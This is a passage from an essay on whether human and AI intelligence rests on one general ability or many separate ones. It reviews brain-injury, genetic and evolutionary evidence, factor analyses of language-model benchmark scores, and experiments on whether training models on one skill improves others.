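The calculation is good evidence that the networks are separate, but people with one good network might still tend to have other good ones. Hampshire and Owen accept this, so they also simulated people whose networks were correlated to varying degrees, used the scans to predict how these people would score, and looked for the correlation that best reproduced the real scores. It was close to zero. But this assumes that average activity in 16 people is a reliable guide to how tens of thousands of others do the same tests.

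*Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability* (Ashton, Lee and Visser, 2014) describes the two explanations still in contention. One is a higher general ability, and the other is that each test blends several unrelated abilities, as Thomson proposed. The choice between them matters less for AI forecasting than for psychology, because even if each test is a blend, a better reasoning network would still raise scores on most tests.

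### What people lose after a brain injury

A brain scan shows that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. For example, scans often show activity on both sides of the brain when people use language, although the injuries that destroy language are usually on the left.

Some injuries remove one ability and leave others almost untouched. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who couldn't reliably tell a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man. But they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and they could do sums with brackets. The most famous case is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, while his IQ stayed above average.

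Other injuries do more general damage. The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that fluid intelligence depends on a *multiple-demand network*, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that are active in many kinds of difficult task. (These are the regions that Hampshire's team divided in two.) People with frontal injuries often have normal IQs, which is puzzling if the frontal lobes are important. Duncan's answer, as *Binet's Error* explains, is that IQ tests also measure crystallised knowledge, which frontal injuries may spare. In an early study by his team, three patients with frontal injuries did much worse on a test of fluid reasoning than on a standard IQ test, and five patients with injuries elsewhere did not.

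Duncan also devised a task that shows what might be going wrong. Pairs of letters and digits flash on a screen, and people read out only the letters on one side, then switch sides when they see a particular signal. People with frontal injuries may understand the instructions, remember them and still fail to switch. Failures like this would make someone worse at almost any task with several steps.

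Larger studies of patients partly support Duncan. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), Woolgar, Parr and colleagues tested 80 people with injuries to the cortex. Damage to the proposed regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) extracted *g* from the test scores of 241 patients. Low scores were associated with damage to a fairly small set of frontal and parietal areas and to the bundles of nerve fibres connecting them.

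But Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues got a different result in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), which compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal injuries did worse than healthy people on a version of Raven's matrices, and those injured on the right did worst. It made no difference whether the injury had reached the multiple-demand network.

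The comparison was rather weak, though the result looks like a serious problem for Duncan. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network and only 23 had none. Cipolotti and colleagues measured the extent of the damage as the share of the whole injury that fell within the network. By that measure, an injury of 10 cubic centimetres with half of it in the network counts as 50 per cent, while an injury of 100 cubic centimetres with 20 of them in the network counts as only 20 per cent, though it has destroyed four times as much of the network. So the study is better evidence that the right frontal lobe matters than that the rest of the network doesn't matter.

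All these studies suggest the brain has both specialised parts and some widely shared ones. They show what happens when a part gets worse, and as with the car battery, that may be a poor guide to what would happen if the part got better.

### Evolved modules

Psychologists who think that the mind consists of modules often mean something narrower than parts that can be improved separately. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as fast, automatic systems that can't use most of what a person knows. For example, in one well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but that reasoning did not, since almost anything a person knows might be relevant to deciding what to believe.

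The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went much further. They argued that natural selection had built many special-purpose mechanisms, even for reasoning, because a mechanism designed for one problem usually beats an all-purpose one. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle. Suppose a bar's rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and its four customers are a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. When the puzzle has the same logic but uses letters and numbers on cards, most people get it wrong. Cosmides and Tooby reported that fewer than 25 per cent of people solved puzzles about ordinary factual rules, while 65 to 80 per cent solved puzzles about rules for who is entitled to a benefit. They concluded that people have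 an evolved mechanism for catching cheats.

One objection is that everyone gets a lot of practice with rules like this. Children with siblings, for example, spend years checking for cheating. Cosmides had tried to rule out practice as the explanation by testing people on invented rules, such as one that only men with tattoos may eat cassava root, and they still did well. But people could have learned the general idea of a permission from familiar rules and applied it to new ones.

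### One learning procedure in many places

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that all areas of the cortex perform the same basic operation, and that they do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs. Most of the cortex has the same six layers, with cells arranged in similar vertical columns, whether the area handles sight, touch or planning.

The most striking evidence comes from newborn ferrets, whose brains are still at an early stage of wiring. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes and cut the input from the ears to a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing.

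The laboratory reported in 2000 that cells in this hearing cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Neighbouring cells formed a map of the angles, though a less orderly one than usual. In a second experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They taught the animals to go one way for a reward when they heard a sound, and the other way when they saw a light with the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets mostly went the way they had learned for light, so they seem to have been seeing with their hearing cortex.

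Human brains can do something similar. In 2000 doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who read Braille well until a stroke damaged the areas that handle vision in sighted people. Afterwards she could still feel the dots normally, but she couldn't read them.

The area that responds to written words is the best example of a specialised brain region that can't have evolved for its task. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read. Yet nearly all readers have this small area, towards the back of the left side of the brain. People with damage there may be able to write a letter but not read it back. In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues scanned 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read and some of whom had learned as adults. The better they read, the more strongly this area responded to writing, including among those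 who had learned late.

A brain injury that destroys one skill and a brain region that responds to only one kind of input are both compatible with a general learner. If a hotel hires 100 identical trainees and sends half to the kitchen and half to the front desk, then ten years later it can't serve dinner without the first group or check in a guest without the second. An outsider might mistake the two groups for different kinds of recruits. A better way of training people at the start would have improved both departments.

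The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children's brains develop in roughly this way and become more modular with age. Researchers call this approach *neuroconstructivism*, and *Intelligence as a Developing Function* applies it to intelligence.

Genes still help determine how the cortex is organized. The reading area appears in nearly the same place in different people, probably because that part of the brain already has good connections to the language areas. In mice, switching off a gene called *Emx2* makes the visual area of the cortex smaller and the frontal areas larger. The ferret experiments show only that one sensory area can do another's job, not that any patch of cortex could learn to plan.

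About four-fifths of a person's neurons are outside the cortex, in the cerebellum at the back of the head, which has a quite different layout. In 2023, researchers sorted cells from across the human brain into more than 3,000 groups, and much of the variety was in the older regions below the cortex. This is some of the best anatomical evidence for Hanson, because a general learner may need many other systems to guide what it pays attention to, remembers and wants. But nobody knows how many of these systems a designer would have to copy. Many presumably deal with breathing, hunger and sleep, which an AI doesn't need.

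### Hundreds of genetic variants

Genetic evidence seems at first to favour many small pieces. In 2018 the geneticist Jeanne Savage and her colleagues analysed DNA from 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome where common variants (places where people's DNA differs) were linked to intelligence. Each has a tiny effect. Even a score that combined variants from across the genome predicted only about 5 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people, so there are almost certainly many more variants to find.

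But many of these variants affect more than one ability. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and his colleagues examined the genetics of performance on seven mental tests, using data from up to about 330,000 people in Britain. A single general factor accounted for about 58 per cent of the genetic variance in the scores, and the rest was more specific to individual tests.

We can't infer much from either number about how many parts the mind has. These studies investigate the causes of differences between people, which is also the stated subject of the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Suppose all thinking depended on one mechanism, whose speed depended slightly on each of 1,000 genes. A big enough study would find 1,000 variants, even though there was only one mechanism. Similarly, geneticists have found about 12,000 variants linked to height, but this doesn't mean bones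 grow in 12,000 different ways.

The general genetic factor is no better evidence for a single mechanism, because one gene can affect the whole brain. Phenylketonuria is an extreme example. In this inherited disorder, faults in one gene keep the body from properly breaking down a component of protein. Without a special diet, this causes severe intellectual disability and can harm nearly all of a child's mental abilities, but no one would call that gene the mechanism of intelligence.

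Variants that everyone shares don't show up in such studies. To learn how the parts work, researchers would have to trace variants' effects through cells and brain circuits. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025) say in *Those Evenings of the Brain* that they are still "tramping" towards a molecular biology of intelligence.

### A small change since the chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids this problem, because it can reveal what all humans have and chimpanzees lack. The two brains have the same major parts in much the same arrangement. The main visible difference is that the human brain is about three times as large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion nerve cells in the human brain, roughly what they would expect in an ordinary primate brain scaled up to that size.

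The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, and most of the growth in human brain size happened in the last two or three million. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used this history as evidence about how quickly improvements in thinking become harder to find. Evolution got from an animal that cracks nuts with stones to one that builds rockets without a brain a thousand times larger or a vastly longer time. He argued that this would be surprising if each improvement had been much harder to find than the one before.

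The short interval also limits how much new machinery evolution could have added. In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that natural selection could spread a new gene through a population about once every 300 generations. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations, enough for 800 such changes. Those would have to cover upright walking, hands, teeth and skin as well as the brain. Later biologists have found ways that selection could work faster, so the real number could be several times higher. Even so, it is hard to see how evolution could have produced thousands of complicated mental modules from scratch in that time. It seems much more likely that it adjusted the size, timing and connections of parts that apes already had.

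This fits Yudkowsky's view that a small change in design can have enormous consequences, but it doesn't show that the change was a major innovation. If the human brain is mostly a larger ape brain, AI developers may need more chips rather than a new design.

### The cultural reply

Hanson credits culture with most of the human advantage. He thinks sharing culture probably has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have been enough to cross it. He also thinks this difference at first only let humans innovate faster, and didn't directly make them better at doing things.

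A toy model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose that in each generation, young apes learn 97 per cent of what the adults know, and the group's discoveries add another 2 per cent. Knowledge then shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, and after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, almost none is left. If slightly better brains let the young learn 99 per cent instead, knowledge grows by 1 per cent per generation and increases about 21,000-fold over the same period.

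The historical record fits this fairly well. People with roughly modern skulls have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and science much later. Brains did not grow during those 12,000 years and may have shrunk a little. People with modern brains also do badly without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. They had eaten large amounts of nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely.

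In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

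| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

If humans had more general intelligence from an early age, the children should have been ahead in both kinds of test. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, which let children learn what people in their culture know.

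This is good evidence for Hanson, but it has two problems. The experimenters were human, so only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. Also, a general ability that takes ten years to develop might barely show at two and a half, when a chimpanzee of the same age is already more mature.

Culture also can't be the whole explanation, because apes have had the chance to learn it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. This was an unfair test, because chimpanzees are badly equipped for speech. Other apes have done much better with sign language or symbols, but none has come close to an ordinary five-year-old. Something in the human brain lets people use what others teach them.

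Hanson's threshold is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. If a minor change in the brain let humans build up culture, then a minor change in design had a huge effect, as Yudkowsky says. The two disagree about whether an AI project could repeat this. Early humans had almost no accumulated knowledge to learn from, and the apes around them couldn't copy the knowledge they built up. A language model and its rivals all start with much of what people have written. To repeat the human leap, an AI would need to cross some other threshold that its rivals couldn't cross by learning from the same material.

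## Do AI systems have a general factor?

Spearman's method works on any table of test scores, so researchers have tried it on AI systems. Each row is a model instead of a person, and each column is a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at law and coding, the scores form a positive manifold, and factor analysis will find a general factor.

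Models are easier to test than people. They don't get bored, and developers and independent testers have already published thousands of scores. But psychologists try to recruit people who have no connection to one another, while most leading models come from a handful of companies and many are closely related. For example, a developer may release large, medium and small versions of the same model, and other people then modify all three.

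### A large first factor

In an early large study of this kind, published in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Ilić and Gignac thought the factor resembled crystallised knowledge more than fluid reasoning, so they proposed calling it "artificial general achievement" instead of intelligence.

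Later studies have mostly found an even larger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, whereas loadings in the three human test batteries described earlier went as low as 0.31.

The most recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses the same company's scores from 6 July 2026. It includes four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer-service conversations. Zhu decided beforehand to keep a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor from random numbers would, and only one factor passed. By that rule, the work benchmarks did not form a factor separate from exam-style science questions, although it would have been reasonable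 to expect them to.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in models' creative work, with one large factor across six domains, including storytelling. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for differences in fluid reasoning, so creativity doesn't seem to be just reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
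| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

Twelve human tests that all correlated at 0.4 would give a first component of 45 per cent, so these are big numbers.

The smallest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The first component explained about half the variance, which is within the usual human range. Epoch used a more varied set of tests, including a factory-building video game, questions about videos and computer-use tasks. Many models had taken only some of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Either the mix of tests or the method of estimating scores could have changed the result.

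Epoch also found a second component, only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored higher on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and lower if they were good at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The essay's author couldn't explain this pattern until a colleague recognised it as that of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

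In a later analysis, Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model that ranks high on a coding benchmark therefore tends to rank high on a mathematics benchmark too.

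The number of smaller factors below the general factor is much less certain. Zhu mentions one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models. The second study used different tests and a looser rule for deciding which factors to keep, so the number of abilities found depends partly on the rule the researcher chooses.

### One number per model

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index on the assumption that one dimension is enough to measure capability. The index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, and a model scores higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. It can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 40 per cent on a hard one. If model C scores 80 per cent on the easy benchmark and 20 per cent on the hard one, the difference shows how much harder the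 second benchmark is, so Epoch AI can estimate how far apart A and B are. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, at about 137 on the scale and its o3, from April 2025, at about 147.

This procedure produces a single number for each model whether or not a single ability exists. Epoch argues that the number is useful because it predicts the individual scores well.

Zhu tested the same idea more strictly, by hiding each work benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. A plain average of those 11 predicted 77 per cent of the variation between models, and three factors predicted only slightly more, 81 per cent. The three factors did better only with simple linear methods. The average did better with methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well.

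### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer studied how the factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Most of the scores were missing, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and new models are rarely tested on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

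He then left out the science benchmark, which gave him 22 models, and divided them by release date.

| Period | What developers were doing | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | Making early language models larger | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Training very large models with similar designs | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | Trying more varied designs | 7 | 80% |
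| September 2024 onwards | Training reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest when every company followed the same recipe and weakened as companies began to specialise.

The 64 per cent is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. To show how misleading small groups can be, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64 per cent or more. With four models, chance alone can produce an even larger first component, and Krakauer accepts that he can't run the test. So those four models might have no general factor or a strong one.

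When he pooled the models instead, adding them one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90 per cent.

Krakauer has better evidence from the two middle periods. Across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. That could reflect specialisation or a ceiling effect. By 2024 the best models scored over 90 per cent on some of these benchmarks. Once every model is close to full marks, the remaining differences depend partly on luck and badly written questions, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before. Krakauer himself points out that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

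Krakauer also removed the general factor to see what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like measuring each model's five scores from their own average. The five leftovers must then add up to zero. If each has a variance of *v* and they correlate at *r* on average, the variance of their sum is:

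5*v* + 20*rv* = 0

This makes *r* equal to −0.25, whatever the models are like.

The individual pairs are more informative than the average. After he removed the factor, competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. This suggests two groups of abilities under the general factor, one for difficult reasoning and one for carrying out familiar procedures, though with only 19 models this is little more than a reasonable guess.

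### What makes the factor look bigger

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a general factor. Suppose coding and translation are unrelated skills, and separate teams improve each by 10 points a year. Individual models differ from the trend by about 5 points in either direction, independently for the two skills. The skills would correlate at 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but at 0.08 among models released within the same six months.

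Training data has a similar effect. Developers train most language models on much of the same internet text, which contains plenty of chemistry and law. A model that absorbs more of this text will know more about both, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law.

Developers also work on many benchmarks at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published results on nineteen. A company with more money and better engineers can improve all nineteen scores, even if each takes a separate effort. Human test-takers rarely put comparable resources into preparing for every test in a battery.

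To correct for release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar correction to the 2026 data, and the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. But this estimate was uncertain, and the true drop could have been zero or more than 30 percentage points.

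These corrections may also remove too much. If models have a general ability and developers have been improving it, that improvement is part of the time trend, so correcting for the trend removes it. The corrected figures may therefore be too low, though the raw ones are probably too high.

Kearns corrected for model size instead, using 19 sets of difficult questions and a large collection of openly available models. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and ceilings, one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance gave way to two, with 41 and 36 per cent. But rescaling without the size correction gave nearly the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the size correction doesn't seem to have caused the split.

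The most thorough correction is in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. Many entries on the public leaderboard they studied are modified copies of a few original models, so an ordinary analysis counts nearly the same model many times. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who submitted each model, its size and the kind of training it had received. They still found a general factor, and it rose reliably with model size. They preferred a structure in which each benchmark also measures something of its own.

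Their results are a reason to be careful with rankings. When they ranked the models by the general factor, only one model from the original leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent, though about 90 per cent of that group stayed in the top 10 per cent.

None of these methods fully corrects for shared training text or for developers who prepare for every benchmark at once. Companies rarely publish the details needed to do this.

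### Easy for people, hard for models

Even if AI systems have a strong general factor, a model can be much better at some tasks than at others. Factor analysis puts every test on the same scale, with an average of 0, so it ignores how hard each test is. If every model scored between 1 and 5 per cent on a task that a child finds easy, and the models that were better overall scored higher, that task would still fit the general factor well.

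Haznitrama and colleagues looked for this kind of unevenness by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. On one of them, a version of Raven's matrices, people got about 81 per cent right when the puzzles were pictures, but only about 43 per cent when the researchers turned them into rows of symbols. The models tended to do better with symbols than with pictures.

Another test was to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. People find this hard because they forget which boxes they have opened. The models had a complete record of their previous moves, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one picture version and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information.

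Eight of the ten models showed no correlation, or a slightly negative one, between how hard tasks were for the model and how hard they were for people. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, so this mismatch may be shrinking. The study had only 11 human participants for most of these comparisons, and companies have since released much stronger models.

People and models are hard to place on one scale because their abilities are uneven in different ways. Most people do very well on the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single score can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

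An August 2026 version of the capabilities index therefore has four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models had passed every group of human experts on the science scale, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The science result reflects recall of facts from a whole field more than the ability to do research.

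The four scales also predict missing scores better than one scale does, but this doesn't show that models have exactly four abilities. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, so several sets of scales fitted the data about equally well. To settle on one set, the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that a company's new model is usually better than its last one. The fourth scale also seems to reflect when models came out more than a kind of thinking, because nobody had run its main tests on recent models.

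### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

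A contingent world and a deep world can produce identical scores. Suppose three companies in a contingent world have budgets of $30 million, $60 million and $90 million, and each splits its money equally between coding, mathematics and translation. If each million dollars spent on a skill adds one point to that skill's score, their models score 10, 20 and 30 on all three skills. In a deep world, three models with general abilities of 10, 20 and 30 would get the same scores.

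The equations match as well. In the contingent world, the developer's budget, *b*, takes the place of *g* in Spearman's equation for a test score:

*z*₁ = *a*₁*b* + *s*₁

The correlation between two tests is still the product of their loadings. A researcher who has only the scores can't tell whether the common cause is the company's funding or something in the model, much as Thomson's separate elements could produce the same correlations as Spearman's single ability.

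The two worlds produce different scores when a company spends unevenly. Suppose the middle company spends its next $60 million entirely on mathematics. In the contingent world, its mathematics score rises from 20 to 80 and its other two scores stay at 20. In the deep world, the spending raises its general ability from 20 to 40, so all three scores rise to 40.

A local takeoff would therefore be easier in a deep world, where one advance could put a project ahead in every field at once. In a contingent world, a very rich project could also lead in every field, but its lead would depend on how much more it could spend than its rivals.

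Epoch thinks the Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and practical computer tasks, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch gives more weight to companies' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries. Companies would have less reason to buy this material if improving one ability improved the rest, though the specialised training may help more widely than they intended.

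Hardy and colleagues found another sign of separate abilities. After accounting for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions did much better on an instruction-following test but tended to do worse on a test of informal reasoning. In a purely deep world, a developer couldn't trade one ability for another like this. But the study compared finished models, which also differed in other ways.

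Some of AI's history supports the deep world, since early language models beat many specialised programs without much preparation for particular tasks. But Epoch points out that AlphaGo looked more like the contingent world, because it could only play Go.

Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. If the best models overall are also the best at a skill developers have never prepared for, money spent on that skill can't be the reason. The three psychological tests are a fair attempt at this. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a model's overall result on them correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, which favours a deep world. But the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative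 to strongly positive.

It's also hard to know which tests are unusual for a model, because companies don't publish everything they train on. A test that looks obscure may resemble thousands of examples the model has already seen. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a model on one skill and measuring its other skills before and after, which shows whether the training improved them too.

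## When an AI system learns one skill, do others improve?

In a purely deep world, training a language model on mathematics would improve everything it does, while in a purely contingent world it would improve only the model's mathematics.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on only mathematics problems in two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which here came from a larger model.

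After reinforcement learning, the model did better on all eight tests outside mathematics. The model trained instead to imitate long written reasoning improved about as much on graduate science questions, but it got worse at coding, and its score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 per cent.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and problems from the same collection, and also tried it on Google's Gemma 3. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

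| Test | Qwen, 2025 | Qwen, 2026 | Gemma, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
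| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The planning scores look unreliable. The same untrained Qwen model scored 11 per cent in the first study and 54 per cent in the second, yet the two trained models finished within a point of each other. The first team's marking program probably rejected many of the untrained model's answers because of their format. If so, most of the apparent gain in planning came from learning to format answers.

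Gemma's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. It gained only 2 points in mathematics, so little improvement could transfer to other skills. Its tool use still improved by 9 points, but better mathematics is unlikely to have caused that.

In the later study, Qwen gained 12 points in mathematics and 5 or 6 in coding and science, but lost 7 or 8 in following instructions and using tools. The gains in coding and science are real transfer, but the results are far from what we would expect if a common factor multiplied every ability.

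Imitation did even worse in the later study, and both models fell to 0 on one set of science questions. But answers to those questions were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so models that had learned to write out long chains of reasoning may have reached the limit before finishing.

Huan's team thought reinforcement learning transfers better because it disturbs a model's internal representations less. Their measurements support this only partly. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average disturbance was nearly the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation of long reasoning (38.2), although the two models' scores were very different.

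### Subjects that get little help

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025, led by a different Cheng) trained a separate copy of a model for each of six subjects, using 3,000 examples per subject, then tested every copy on all six. They got similar results with two sizes of Qwen model.

The models improved at mathematics, coding and science when they were trained on other subjects. They improved very little at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting what a program will do unless they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers' explanation is that the models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helped them use that knowledge. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports much the same pattern in a newer, smaller Qwen model.

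Training on other subjects raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests more than on hard ones. This is evidence against the idea that transfer alone will produce expert ability.

The most striking gap was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Models that other teams had trained on mathematics scored about 1 per cent, while models trained on all six subjects scored 39 and 45 per cent. But partly correct answers earned credit, so even guessing should have scored above 1 per cent. Some of the gap may come from another problem with answer format.

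Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. *Vero* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that training on a single kind of task often left performance on other kinds unchanged or made it worse. In one model, scores for describing images and following instructions fell by 7 to 14 points. *Gym-V* (2026) suggests that a model trained on geometry problems may do worse on puzzles that must be worked through step by step, because it has learned to read the picture and answer at once.

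In *Vero*, the harm disappeared when the researchers mixed all the tasks together, even though the total number of training examples stayed the same. So training a model on many things is a fairly simple way to make it good at many things. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training material.

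### Better working habits

The experiments above mostly used short questions. Surge AI, a company that makes training tasks for AI developers, has tested whether longer tasks teach something more general. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. None of the tasks was software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent, or about 42 more of its 731 tasks.

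The model seems to have learned better habits. It ran formal tests in 73 per cent of its software repairs, up from 38 per cent, and added about 112 lines of code on average, down from 416.

This is some of the best evidence for transfer between very different jobs, but it comes from a single training run by a company that sells this kind of material. The model also began by imitating 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of Kimi's general habits instead of learning them from office work.

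A later Surge experiment used a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside coding benchmarks by 5 to 20 points. On the benchmark with the 20-point gain, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5. All the training and testing involved code, so the result shows that the model could handle new kinds of coding task but doesn't show whether the training improved any other skill.

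Before training, most of the model's failed attempts were nearly correct. On one benchmark, the typical failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested change but missed a requirement or broke something that used to work. When one faulty part makes the whole job fail, slightly better checking can raise the success rate a lot without much improvement in underlying programming ability.

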